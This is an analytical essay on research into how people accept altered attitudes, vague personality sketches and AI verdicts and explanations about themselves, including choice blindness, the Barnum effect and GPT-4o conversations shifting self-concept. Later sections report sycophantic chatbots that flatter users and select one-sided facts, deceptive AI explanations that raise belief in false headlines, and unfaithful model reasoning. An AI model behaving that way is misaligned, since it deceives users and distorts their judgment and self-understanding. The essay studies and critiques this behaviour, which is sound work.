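People may miss a swap between photos of strangers because the faces are easy to confuse and attractiveness is a matter of taste. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested whether people would also miss a reversal of their moral attitudes. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). When participants turned back to the first page, a strip of paper had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions of two statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden from monitoring email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once,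 according to three raters who didn't know the original view.

Researchers then used the method during election campaigns. In the 2010 Swedish election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered people's answers on issues such as petrol tax so that the total favoured the opposing coalition (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues did the same before Argentina's 2015 presidential run-off, in the street and online (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017). Strandberg, Olson and colleagues asked New Yorkers to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on traits such as courage, then moved their ratings towards the middle (*Depolarizing American voters*, 2020).

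| Altered answers | Study | Share noticed or corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Moral principles | Hall and colleagues | 44%, including claims made afterwards |
| Current moral issues | Hall and colleagues | 50%, including claims made afterwards |
| Swedish election issues | Hall and colleagues | 22% of those discussed |
| Argentine political issues, in person | Rieznik and colleagues | 40% |
| Argentine political issues, online | Rieznik and colleagues | 45% |
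| Ratings of Clinton and Trump | Strandberg and colleagues | 12% of those discussed |

The American rate is probably so low because many of the changes were small, making a strong preference look mild. The other studies moved answers to the opposite side of the scale, and people still missed at least half of the changes.

The effect on votes differed sharply between countries. In Sweden, people who had seen an altered total shifted their voting intention by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 2 points in a group whose answers were left alone. Hall and colleagues report that 48% were open to switching coalitions, but that figure includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. In Argentina, nobody interviewed in person who had a preferred candidate abandoned that candidate. The American participants explained their new moderation fluently, but rated Clinton's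 and Trump's competence no differently than the comparison group did.

### How long the changes last

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether accepting an altered answer as one's own changes later answers. Across two experiments, 372 people rated policy statements on a tablet, which then moved two of their answers across the midpoint of the scale. Half of the participants only had to confirm their answers, and the rest also had to explain them. Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. They rated the same statements again a few minutes later and about a week later.

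When people accepted the altered answer, their own ratings moved towards it. Across the two experiments combined, the estimated shift was about 20 points out of 100 for people who had only confirmed the answer and 30 for those who had explained it. A week later, the shifts were still about 10 and 20 points. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found that swapping faces changed people's preferences straight afterwards, but Strandberg and colleagues note that this effect had gone within a week.

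The large figures need some care because they cover only the people who accepted the swap, and those people had been less confident in their answers to begin with. A fairer method compares all the altered answers, corrected or not, with the unaltered ones, because the answers to alter were picked at random. By that comparison, one brief deception still had a lasting effect, but a much smaller one, with a shift of about 12 points after a few minutes and 5 to 7 points after a week.

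The same problem weakens the finding that explaining an answer deepens the change. People who had to explain their answers corrected about 55% of the altered ones, compared with 45% for people who did not, so those who still accepted them may have held unusually weak views. Averaged over all the altered answers, explaining added only about 3 points to the shift, and this was not statistically reliable in either experiment. Among people who accepted an altered answer, those who talked about it for longer did not change more.

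### Noticing without saying so

The most serious challenge to choice blindness is that people may notice the swap and keep quiet. Grassi and colleagues asked 41 people to choose between colour photographs on a computer and swapped eight of the choices. People objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers showed them all the pairs and asked which ones had been swapped. They picked out 83% of the swaps they had let pass, and wrongly picked only about 3% of the untouched pairs. Nine of the ten people who never objected during the experiment said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it.

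The result was weaker in a second experiment with black-and-white faces, where 23 people later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. But faces are hard to remember, and the participants later identified only 53% of the swaps they had objected to aloud. If people remember swaps they notice silently as well as swaps they object to, then after allowing for wrong guesses, the participants had noticed nearly half of the swaps they let pass. Their pupils also widened, on average, for swaps they neither mentioned nor identified later.

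Grassi and colleagues caution that their results may not fully apply to experiments on paper, and there is some reason to think that fewer participants in the moral survey noticed a reversal without saying so. Hall and colleagues told participants exactly how the trick worked and asked whether they had suspected anything. For the statements about current issues, participants claimed to have noticed only another 1.4% of the reversals. It was also easy for them to speak up during the survey, because they could say they had misread the form.

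In Argentina, Rieznik and colleagues found that online participants reported less confidence in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they declined the chance to change them. They may have sensed that an answer was wrong without recognising that someone else had altered it.

### A description that fits everyone

The Barnum effect is the tendency to accept a vague, general personality description as a precise description of oneself. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) demonstrated it on his own psychology class. Thirty-nine students filled in a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were identical, and Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from a newsstand astrology book.

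The students gave the sketch an average of about 4.3 out of 5 for how well it revealed their basic characteristics, and they accepted an average of 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. All but one agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, and 28 agreed that security was one of their major goals in life.

Most of the students in Forer's study were probably right to accept the statements in the personality sketch, since the statements were true of nearly everyone. Forer thought their mistake was to credit the test for this. Their ratings of the questionnaire bore no clear relation to how many statements they had accepted. The most critical student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch 2 out of 5, but still gave the questionnaire 4.

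Forer didn't give any students a sketch based on their real answers, so his experiment can't show whether they would have preferred an individual one. He also didn't ask them to rate themselves before and after, so he measured whether they accepted the sketch, not whether it changed how they saw themselves. The values study with the chatbot Day did include both personal and random versions, and participants rated the personal ones higher.

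### Weak attitudes, vague questions and flattery

These experiments suggest that people are most likely to revise a self-assessment when they hold it weakly. The evidence for this is fairly good if holding it weakly means having little confidence in the particular answer. In the two experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, average confidence was 70 and 77 out of 100 for the altered answers that people corrected, and 56 and 58 for those they accepted. In the moral survey, people were also more likely to notice a reversal when their rating had been extreme, although those reversals were larger and so perhaps easier to spot. But they still missed 31% of the reversals when their answer had been at the very end of the scale.

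People who described their moral opinions as strong caught no more reversals than anyone else, and in Sweden the same was true of people who called themselves politically engaged or certain. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* compared choices that were more and less relevant to the self. Adolescents noticed 11% of swaps at the time for the more relevant choices and 10% for the less relevant ones.

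Confidence also seems to matter more for noticing a change than for resisting it afterwards. Strandberg and colleagues found that people's initial confidence did not predict how far their attitudes later moved. In their second experiment, people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test (the source of the puzzles Shaw and Nave used with a chatbot) corrected more of the altered answers, but their scores did not predict the size of the later shift either.

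Bem's theory and Forer's sketch both imply that people's answers to vague questions should be easier to change, but there is little direct evidence for this. Hall and colleagues expected people to miss more reversals of abstract principles than of concrete issues, but found no overall difference once they counted people who said only afterwards that they had noticed. However, an abstract question is not necessarily ambiguous. Someone can be sure that harming the innocent is always wrong and still be unsure whether "secure and stable" describes a country's borders or its politics.

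People also tend to prefer positive statements about themselves and reject negative ones, according to DW's *The psychology behind why we believe in horoscopes*. The altered American surveys labelled people "open-minded", and 94% justified that result. But 90% of the comparison group justified their real scores, so the compliment may have added little. In Forer's class, 35 of the 39 students accepted the unflattering statement that they were "worrisome and insecure inside", but only 12 accepted that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. Flattery probably makes people more likely to accept an account of themselves, but none of these experiments tested this by giving people flattering and unflattering versions of the same false feedback.

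### When the account is openly someone else's

Choice blindness is only a partial parallel to what happened to P6. Like him, participants in those experiments endorsed an answer that contradicted the one they had given, but they believed that the answer was their own. They therefore had good reason to take it seriously, because people generally mark what they mean on a form. To reject it, they had to decide that they had misread the question or ticked the wrong end of the scale, whereas a chatbot user only has to decide that the chatbot is wrong.

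The detection rates are therefore a poor guide to how often people accept a chatbot's account. P6 could see his own answer beside the model's, so there was no hidden swap for him to miss. The experiments do show that having just stated an attitude does surprisingly little to stop people from arguing for its opposite.

The online experiment in Argentina came closer to giving participants a verdict that openly came from an outside source. At the end, Rieznik and colleagues told participants that a complex algorithm had found their opinions to be closer to those of the candidate they did *not* intend to vote for, using terms such as "machine learning" to sound scientific. Only 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% in a group whose answers had not been altered, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

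The algorithm more likely failed because Argentine voters had firm commitments days before a polarised election. Some explained that they felt too strongly to vote for the other side. Their knowing that the verdict wasn't theirs is a less likely reason, because the researchers' in-person experiment used the Swedish method, in which people add up what they take to be their own answers, and that didn't change anyone's vote either. The algorithm also gave no reasons, whereas a chatbot can write a page of them about a value its user has hardly considered.

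The Barnum effect carries over to chatbots more easily, because Forer's students knew that someone else had written the sketch. They were ready to trust the questionnaire after a few accurate statements, which suggests that people could believe claims a chatbot can't support once it has been right about a few things. P6 thought the model had detected his ambition to be rich, which may have made him more willing to believe what it said about national security. Self-perception also carries over if the chatbot quotes the user's own messages as evidence of what they care about.

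A chatbot could also come much closer to the deception used in choice blindness experiments. Suppose it infers from a month of small talk that a user cares little about security, and stores this as a fact about them. Weeks later, it tells the user, "You said that security isn't important to you." The user would have to decide whether to trust their memory or an apparent record of their own words, and no experimenter would later tell them that they had never said it.

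## What a written explanation adds to a verdict

A chatbot's account of a person usually includes a verdict, such as a score or a label, and an explanation that gives reasons for it. P6 read both at once, so his interview can't show whether the 2 for national security alone would have made him doubt himself. Experiments can separate the two by giving some people only the verdict. Most such experiments use news headlines, trivia or exam problems, so applying their results to self-assessments is an inference. But several studies have given people bare verdicts about their own moods and habits.

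### Verdicts about oneself, without reasons

*On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), by Victoria Hollis and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 64 people saw readings of their electrodermal activity, the small changes in skin conductance that come with arousal. The researchers presented the readings as a sign of being "alert and engaged", as a sign of being "stressed", or without interpretation. The framing changed the emotions participants reported, even though they described ways of testing the system. Some overrode their own judgment because they believed the system had privileged information about how they felt.

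A label of only a word or two measurably changed how participants assessed themselves. They had some reason to accept it, since arousal can feel much the same in excitement and in stress, and the label resolved that ambiguity. A skin sensor also detects something people can't observe directly, whereas a chatbot has only what its user typed.

In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017) asked 12 people to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally. As they typed, a gauge called the E-meter moved on the page, supposedly showing an algorithm's assessment of how positive or negative their writing was. It actually moved at random, with a slight drift in one direction, whatever they wrote. Participants' median rating of its accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate".

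A gauge that drifts up or down at random will match about half its users by chance, so some of those ratings may have been accurate reports of a lucky match. The comments are more revealing because they show participants coming up with their own reasons to believe the gauge when nobody had given them any. One excused its mistakes by writing, "I did not give it enough to work with". Another thought that the gauge had scored their writing too negatively, but added that the week really had been hard, as if the algorithm had detected the mood behind the words.

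Springer and colleagues also describe a 2015 study by Warshaw and colleagues of KnowMe, a program that wrote a paragraph about a person's personality based on their social media posts. Users hesitated to correct the paragraph even when they disagreed with it. One said, "At the end of the day, that's who the system says I am".

People accept such verdicts more readily when the verdicts are flattering. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) asked 238 people to give their birth details, take a short personality test and play an investment game with $10,000 in virtual money. Participants then read three predictions about their future investing, which the researchers had prepared in advance but presented as coming from an AI model, from astrology and from their personality type. Half the participants read that they were rational investors who would earn above-average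 returns, and the other half that they were impulsive and would do worse.

On a seven-point scale of how convincing and accurate the prediction was, the flattering AI version scored an estimated 5.10. The unflattering version scored 1.19 points lower, just below the midpoint. So people found invented praise fairly convincing and were neutral about invented criticism, a comparison Forer's experiment lacked. Vanity may explain the gap, but people who already thought of themselves as sensible with money also had grounds to doubt the negative version.

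Lee and colleagues measured how much participants believed the prediction, but did not ask them to rate their own impulsiveness before and after reading it. They also gave no one an accurate prediction for comparison, and the wording was general enough that the Barnum effect could explain much of the belief. People who believed the AI prediction also tended to believe the horoscope, although part of that link may come from a habit of giving high ratings. Analytical thinkers were no more sceptical than other participants.

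### Adding the reasons

Work on older AI systems discouraged researchers who had hoped that explanations would help people catch a system's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues, for example, found in 2021 that explanations made people agree with an AI's recommendations more often whether or not the recommendations were right. Language models now produce explanations by default, in ordinary prose and on almost any subject.

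In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how much the reasons add to a verdict. Their 1,192 American participants rated statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw feedback from an AI, and could then revise each rating. Some saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. About half of the feedback was wrong.

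Wrong labels alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding reasons raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The label alone accounts for about 70% of each total change. If self-assessments work the same way, much of the apparent effect of a chatbot's reasoning may come from the score given with it.

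The claim in the paper's title, that deceptive AI is more convincing than honest AI, is less certain. Wrong feedback contradicts what many people already think, so their views have further to shift than when feedback agrees with them.

People who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test were not reliably better protected. Those who called themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a false explanation. But participants rated their knowledge after rating their beliefs, so a persuasive explanation may itself have made them feel well informed. This makes it hard to apply the result to self-knowledge, where nearly everyone feels like an expert.

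Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Some answers came with an explanation and some without. Explanations raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78%, and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. (The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible from the start.)

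Explanations also made people less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question. The share fell from 71% to 28% for right answers and from 65% to 28% for wrong ones. Kim and colleagues asked only about facts, but a similar drop could matter a great deal for self-assessments, because someone who is unsure what they value has good reason to keep asking.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation. 125 high-school graduates each saw eight difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek's R1 model. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, and they earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

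One group of 25 people saw only the answers. Each of the other four groups also saw one type of explanation, which was either R1's raw reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer written afterwards, or arguments both for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
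| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Cases for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that raw reasoning and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", but their figures support only the claim that they are persuasive. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about 4. Every group that saw an explanation told right answers from wrong ones better than the group that saw none. Wrong answers made up 47.3% of those accepted by the group without explanations, the largest share of any group, compared with 43.9% for the group that saw one-sided explanations.

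With 25 people and about 100 judgments behind each percentage, a 4-point rise could easily be due to chance. The 7-point fall in accepted wrong answers among people who saw both sides could easily be chance too, although the researchers present the two-sided format as the best remedy.

Other evidence suggests that explanations can help. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about evaluating trust, with and without a model's explanations. The explanations made them 29% more accurate and 25% more confident.

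This benefit may not carry over to questions about oneself. A wrong answer to a maths problem usually requires a wrong step, which a reader may spot, but an account of what someone values may be wrong even though every statement in it is true.

### What makes an explanation convincing

The best evidence is for the effects of length and stated confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 179 people estimated the probability that a model's answer to a factual question was right. The researchers separately varied the confidence stated in the answer (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and the length of the explanation (long, short or none). Long explanations from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 were typically 115 words, and short ones 34.

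Surer wording and longer explanations both made people more confident in the answer, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the chance that a person would rate a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5, and people averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

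The models' explanations left out useful information about how likely their answers were to be correct. When Steyvers and colleagues used the probability that GPT-3.5 assigned to its own answers, the same measure reached 0.75, compared with 0.59 for people reading its ordinary explanations. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that a model's internal signal of accuracy is nearly unrelated to the confidence it states. The 95% confidence attached to the score that P10 rejected may therefore have indicated very little about the score's accuracy. It is reasonable to suppose, but not yet established, that length and stated confidence affect self-assessments as they affect factual judgments.

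Quoting the user's words seems likely to make an explanation more convincing. *AI and My Values* (2026), the paper on the values study, reports that personalised explanations strengthened trust. That finding comes from interviews, not from a controlled comparison of explanations with and without quotations. A quotation also gives the user something specific to dispute, as P1 did with the kebab.

In one experiment, a different kind of personalisation made an AI assistant's explanations less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, showed 407 people an expert recommendation on a fictional flood barrier, then had an AI assistant argue against it. The plain assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts most. Tailoring explanations to the participant's job, studies or hobbies weakened this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, as did a warm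 tone, but an assistant that did both was about as persuasive as the plain one.

We can't infer much from this about the effect of quoting people's own messages, because an analogy from someone's job adds nothing to an argument about flood barriers, but a person's messages are the evidence in an argument about their values. Yazan and colleagues also cite research in which explanations that matched people's own criteria for a decision raised agreement in two of three tasks.

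Kim and colleagues added clickable sources to some of Theta's answers, and these are perhaps a closer parallel to quotation. When answers had no explanation, sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. For a self-assessment, the equivalent would be a link to the original message, so that a user could see whether a remark was serious.

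First-person voice may also matter, though "I" can refer to either the assistant or the user. Yazan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a search assistant's first-person expressions of uncertainty lowered people's trust and agreement. In the values study, "I" meant the user, which might make a stranger's claim feel like a memory. However, participants knew who had written it, and the researchers did not test a third-person version.

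Fluency is difficult to test separately, because fluent text usually contains reasons too. The evidence about coherence is better. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it listed put the share at about half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones, though the questions also differed. Danry and colleagues found that people believed false headlines less when the reasons given did not logically support the conclusion.

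So people read explanations critically at least some of the time. But contradictory population figures are easier to catch than the unsupported step that P6 missed.

The last factor is that people assume the system is objective. In the survey by Hollis and colleagues, many of the 188 respondents expected mood trackers to measure emotions objectively. Lee's participants rated the AI prediction 0.66 points more valid than the horoscope, although both made the same claims about them. They rated the supposed personality test about as highly as the AI, so any source that sounds scientific may have the same advantage. The introductions also differed in style, and the astrological one included references to the Moon and Saturn, so the source label may not explain the whole difference. The study did not test whether a more objective-sounding source changes how people rate themselves.

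### Why a plausible explanation is weak evidence

An explanation is strong evidence for a verdict only if the model couldn't have written an equally good one for a different verdict, and language models usually can. Kim and colleagues prepared their materials by asking ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to each question was correct, and then why the wrong answer was.

Danry and colleagues had GPT-3 complete both "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" for each statement. For the statement that the black box in a plane is black, GPT-3 generated a "TRUE" explanation that the box has a coat of paint "commonly known as matte black" and a "FALSE" explanation that it is bright orange to make it easier to see after a crash. Flight recorders are orange, but the researchers' example lists the orange explanation as the deceptive one.

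Being convinced by an explanation can be weak evidence that an answer is right, and the exam experiment gives a rough idea of how weak. Half of all the answers were right, compared with 56% of those that participants accepted after reading the one-sided case.

The same problem can arise with a person's values. In an invented example, a user called Mara tells a chatbot three things about her life over a week, and the chatbot has to rate how important success is to her on a scale from 1 to 6.

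| What Mara wrote (invented) | Case for a 5 | Case for a 2 |
|---|---|---|
| She turned down a promotion that clashed with choir practice. | She won't take a job unless she can give it enough time to excel. | She puts a hobby ahead of her career. |
| She stayed at work until nine to redo a colleague's slides. | She can't bear to present second-rate work. | She wanted to spare her colleague an awkward meeting. |
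| She was annoyed when her sister asked what she earns. | She worries that she should have got further by now. | She finds talk of money and status tiresome. |

Both columns account for every message. If the chatbot shows Mara only the case for a 2, she will recognise the promotion, the slides and her sister's question, and may take this as a sign that the rating is right. But the messages support neither rating if someone who prizes success is about as likely to send them as someone who doesn't. A more useful fact would fit only one column. For example, Mara could say whether she would have taken the promotion if the choir had met on a different night, which the chatbot can only guess.

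Even a good argument may have nothing to do with how the model reached its score. The model might give a rating of 2 because it generally tends to rate some values low, and add the remarks about the choir to justify it. Palod and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning is not always faithful to the process that produced its answer, and cite several studies of this problem, including Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025).

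Readers have trouble telling an explanation written after the answer from the reasoning that led to it. The researchers gave R1's answer to another DeepSeek model, V3, and asked it to explain why the answer was correct. After each exam problem, participants who had seen an explanation reported whether it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They answered yes 83% of the time for V3's explanation, but only 57% of the time for R1's raw reasoning.

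People's feeling that they understand the reasoning is also a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. When participants found the raw reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

An unfaithful explanation can still be worth reading, because it may remind Mara of something true that she had overlooked. That fact is still evidence, however the model arrived at its rating. But she can't assume the explanation describes a pattern the model detected in her messages, and such a pattern may be the main reason she would have trusted its rating over her own.

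## Changes in self-description that people do not notice

P6 and P10 could both read what the model had concluded about them and decide whether to accept it. Most conversations with a chatbot contain no such conclusion. The chatbot makes small talk, agrees, or finishes a sentence, and the user may then describe themselves slightly differently without having seen any claim they could reject. One experiment has tested this directly, using personality ratings. Experiments on flattering chatbots and biased writing assistants add indirect evidence, much of it about political opinions.

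### Nine minutes with GPT-4o

In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's self-concept, the traits they ascribe to themselves, moves towards the personality of a chatbot they talk to. They asked 92 people in the United States to rate how well 20 traits described them, on a slider from 0 to 100%. Twelve traits were desirable, such as cheerful and loyal, and eight were undesirable, such as selfish and cranky. Participants then chatted by text with GPT-4o and rated themselves again.

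Half of the participants chose from a list of personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for. The other half had topics such as why cats are so popular on the internet. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers told GPT-4o to reply in short, natural sentences but gave it no particular personality.

To obtain a trait profile for the chatbot, they prompted GPT-4o to complete the same scale 100 times and averaged the answers. They then added up the gaps between each person's ratings and this profile:

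distance = |person's rating − AI's rating| on trait 1 + … + |person's rating − AI's rating| on trait 20

Each rating counts as a number from 0 to 1, so the distance can range from 0 to 20. If someone rates their own cheerfulness at 0.60 and GPT-4o's average was 0.785, the difference adds 0.185 to the distance.

Among people who discussed personal topics, the average distance fell from 4.19 to 3.83, or from about 21 to about 19 points out of 100 per trait. In the other group it fell from 4.55 to 4.38, or by 0.8 points per trait. Li and colleagues report that this smaller fall was not significant, but it would have just passed the usual threshold without the correction for multiple comparisons, so the result doesn't show that chatting about cats had no effect.

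A better test compares the sizes of the two groups' shifts, which differed significantly (p = 0.026) after an adjustment for the number of turns in each chat. The raw difference is only about one point per trait, and a rough calculation from the published averages suggests it would fall just short of significance without the adjustment.

### GPT-4o's profile is mostly a flattering one

People whose self-descriptions moved towards GPT-4o's profile may have picked up its personality, or they may have described themselves more kindly the second time. The averages for individual traits, given here out of 100, give some idea of which is more likely.

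| Trait | GPT-4o | Participants before | Participants after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | 79.7 | 60.6 | 65.7 |
| Outgoing | 65.8 | 48.4 | 51.7 |
| Cranky | 13.3 | 32.3 | 26.1 |
| Stingy | 9.5 | 35.4 | 29.3 |
| Generous | 65.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 |
| Organized | 68.1 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Affectionate | 65.6 | 69.5 | 68.7 |
| Loyal | 81.4 | 85.3 | 83.3 |

GPT-4o's ratings on the eight undesirable traits averaged 12, compared with 31 for the participants. On those traits and six of the desirable ones, moving toward GPT-4o's ratings also made the participants look better, and their averages moved that way on all 14. GPT-4o and the participants started with almost the same ratings on two others, trustworthy and sincere.

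Only the last four traits in the table can distinguish between the explanations, because on those traits GPT-4o's ratings were less flattering than the participants' own. People who were copying GPT-4o should have lowered their ratings, and people who just felt better about themselves should have raised them. Two averages rose slightly and two fell slightly, so the experiment can't show that GPT-4o's particular personality had any influence.

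Writing about the same personal topics in a diary, without a chatbot, might also have raised participants' opinion of themselves. The topics included an accomplishment they were proud of, their most treasured memory and what they valued in a friendship.

A chatbot with an unattractive personality would be a much clearer test. Li and colleagues warn that someone could build a chatbot that seems anxious or submissive so that its users come to see themselves that way. Their results don't show whether this would work.

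### Ratings also converge without a conversation

The experiment adapted a study by Christopher Welker and colleagues, which found that two people's views of themselves became more similar after they talked to each other. Izuma and Kakinuma (2025) showed in *Not only self-views but also any ratings converge without conversations* that part of this convergence can be a statistical artefact. They had people rate themselves on 60 traits several times, with about ten minutes of arithmetic in between and no contact with anyone. The ratings still converged, apparently because people answered more consistently with practice.

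People's answers can also move closer to a chatbot's profile because they become more consistent, even if their view of themselves stays the same. Suppose someone's settled view of their own cheerfulness is 10 points below GPT-4o's rating. If their first answer differs from that view by 15 points, and is equally likely to be too high or too low, it will be either 5 points above GPT-4o's rating or 25 points below it, for an average gap of 15. If their second answer differs by only 5 points, the gap will be 5 or 15, for an average of 10, which is a third smaller.

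In *Reply to Izuma and Kakinuma* (2025), Welker, Wheatley and Meyer compared their conversation data with data from a new group of 64 people who rated themselves twice, at least a day apart, without a conversation. That group converged too, but significantly less than the people who had talked. Conversation between humans therefore seems to cause some convergence beyond the artefact seen in people who only rated themselves twice.

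Li and colleagues had no group that skipped the chat. They argue that the non-personal group rules out an artefact of rating the same traits twice, since its shift was not significant. That group is a reasonable substitute for a no-chat group, but its ratings shifted 45% as much as the personal group's. If that whole shift came from repeating the ratings, the personal conversations added about one point per trait. Even that might be partly an artefact, because talking about one's own life could make the second set of self-ratings steadier than talking about cats does.

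The same problem affects the finding that people became more alike. In the personal group, the average distance between two participants fell from 5.32 to 5.07, across 1,035 pairs. But those pairs come from only 46 people, each of whom belongs to 45 pairs, so one person's change of mood alters 45 measurements. The significance test treated the pairs as independent, which makes the evidence look far stronger than it is.

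Longer chats were associated with larger shifts (r = 0.245), although length accounted for only about 6% of the variation. Participants could stop whenever they liked once they had chatted for five minutes and completed ten turns. Those who stayed may have been in a good mood, which could have led them both to keep talking and to rate themselves more generously. Only an experiment that randomly assigns chat length could show that longer chats cause larger shifts.

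### What people mean when they report no change

At the end of the study, 33 of the 46 people in the personal group said they had not noticed a change in how they saw themselves, and 13 said they had. Li and colleagues take this to suggest that most participants were unaware of moving towards the AI. But a shift in the average doesn't mean that everyone shifted. If individual results followed roughly a bell curve, about three in ten of all 92 participants ended up further from GPT-4o's profile than they began. Some of the 33 were probably right that they hadn't changed. The researchers don't report whether the 13 who noticed a change had moved further than the rest.

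The shift is also hard to notice because it is small. Participants' second ratings differed from their first by an average of about 8 points per trait, up or down, and most of these changes cancelled out. Few people could detect a two-point drift among changes of that size, or remember where they had set 20 sliders.

The question was also narrow. Li and colleagues asked only whether people had noticed a change, so the answers don't show what the 13 thought had caused it. People can fail to notice that their self-description has changed, much as Bem and McConnell's essay writers missed the change in their attitudes. They can also know what they now think but fail to notice the influence on them, for instance by taking a one-sided chatbot for a neutral one. Or they can notice both the change and the chatbot's part in the conversation, yet credit the change to their own reflection.

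### Chatbots that agree with their users

The researchers searched all 1,919 turns of conversation for the traits on their scale and found only 13 that mentioned one. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4o changed people's ratings by telling them outright that they were generous or loyal. But a keyword search would miss a reply like "What a lovely thing to do for your brother!" Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, could therefore have contributed to the change in ratings.

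An AI system's agreement on an unrelated subject may be enough to change how people describe themselves. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, according to Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026), participants discussed gun control with GPT-4o. Depending on the group, the model was told to affirm their views, told to question them, or given no instructions. A comparison group chatted about cats and dogs. The later experiments added other models and other political issues.

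Sycophantic chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain. They also inflated people's belief that they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, although the conversations were about politics. This supports the suspicion that Li and colleagues measured a general rise in self-regard, but people rated themselves relative to others. Someone whose view of gun control has just been confirmed may rate themselves higher only because they think somewhat worse of everyone who disagrees.

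Participants rated the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so they evidently noticed a slant only when it went against them. The third experiment separated compliments from content. A one-sided choice of facts was the main cause of the added certainty, whereas people's enjoyment came from the validation. A user who is alert to compliments could therefore miss the one-sided facts that affect their judgment.

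In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Afterwards, the people whose conduct was endorsed rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of being "in the right", and were less willing to apologise or make amends. The study had no neutral group, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from endorsement raising people's opinion of their conduct and how much from disapproval lowering it.

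These models did comment on what the user had done, so their influence was less hidden than GPT-4o's in the personality study. Yet participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In another experiment, 801 people read advice about an imagined conflict, and the researchers told some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. People trusted the advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but it affected their judgment just as much. In a separate experiment, a neutral, machine-like tone did not protect people from this influence either.

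A user who already believes something about themselves may not notice that a model's agreement is influencing them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how such agreement can make even someone who reasons well more certain. A sycophantic model picks examples that fit the user's hypothesis, and the user treats them as a fair sample of the evidence. When people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers, an ordinary chatbot was as unhelpful as one instructed to supply confirming examples. Both made people more confident and less likely to find the rule.

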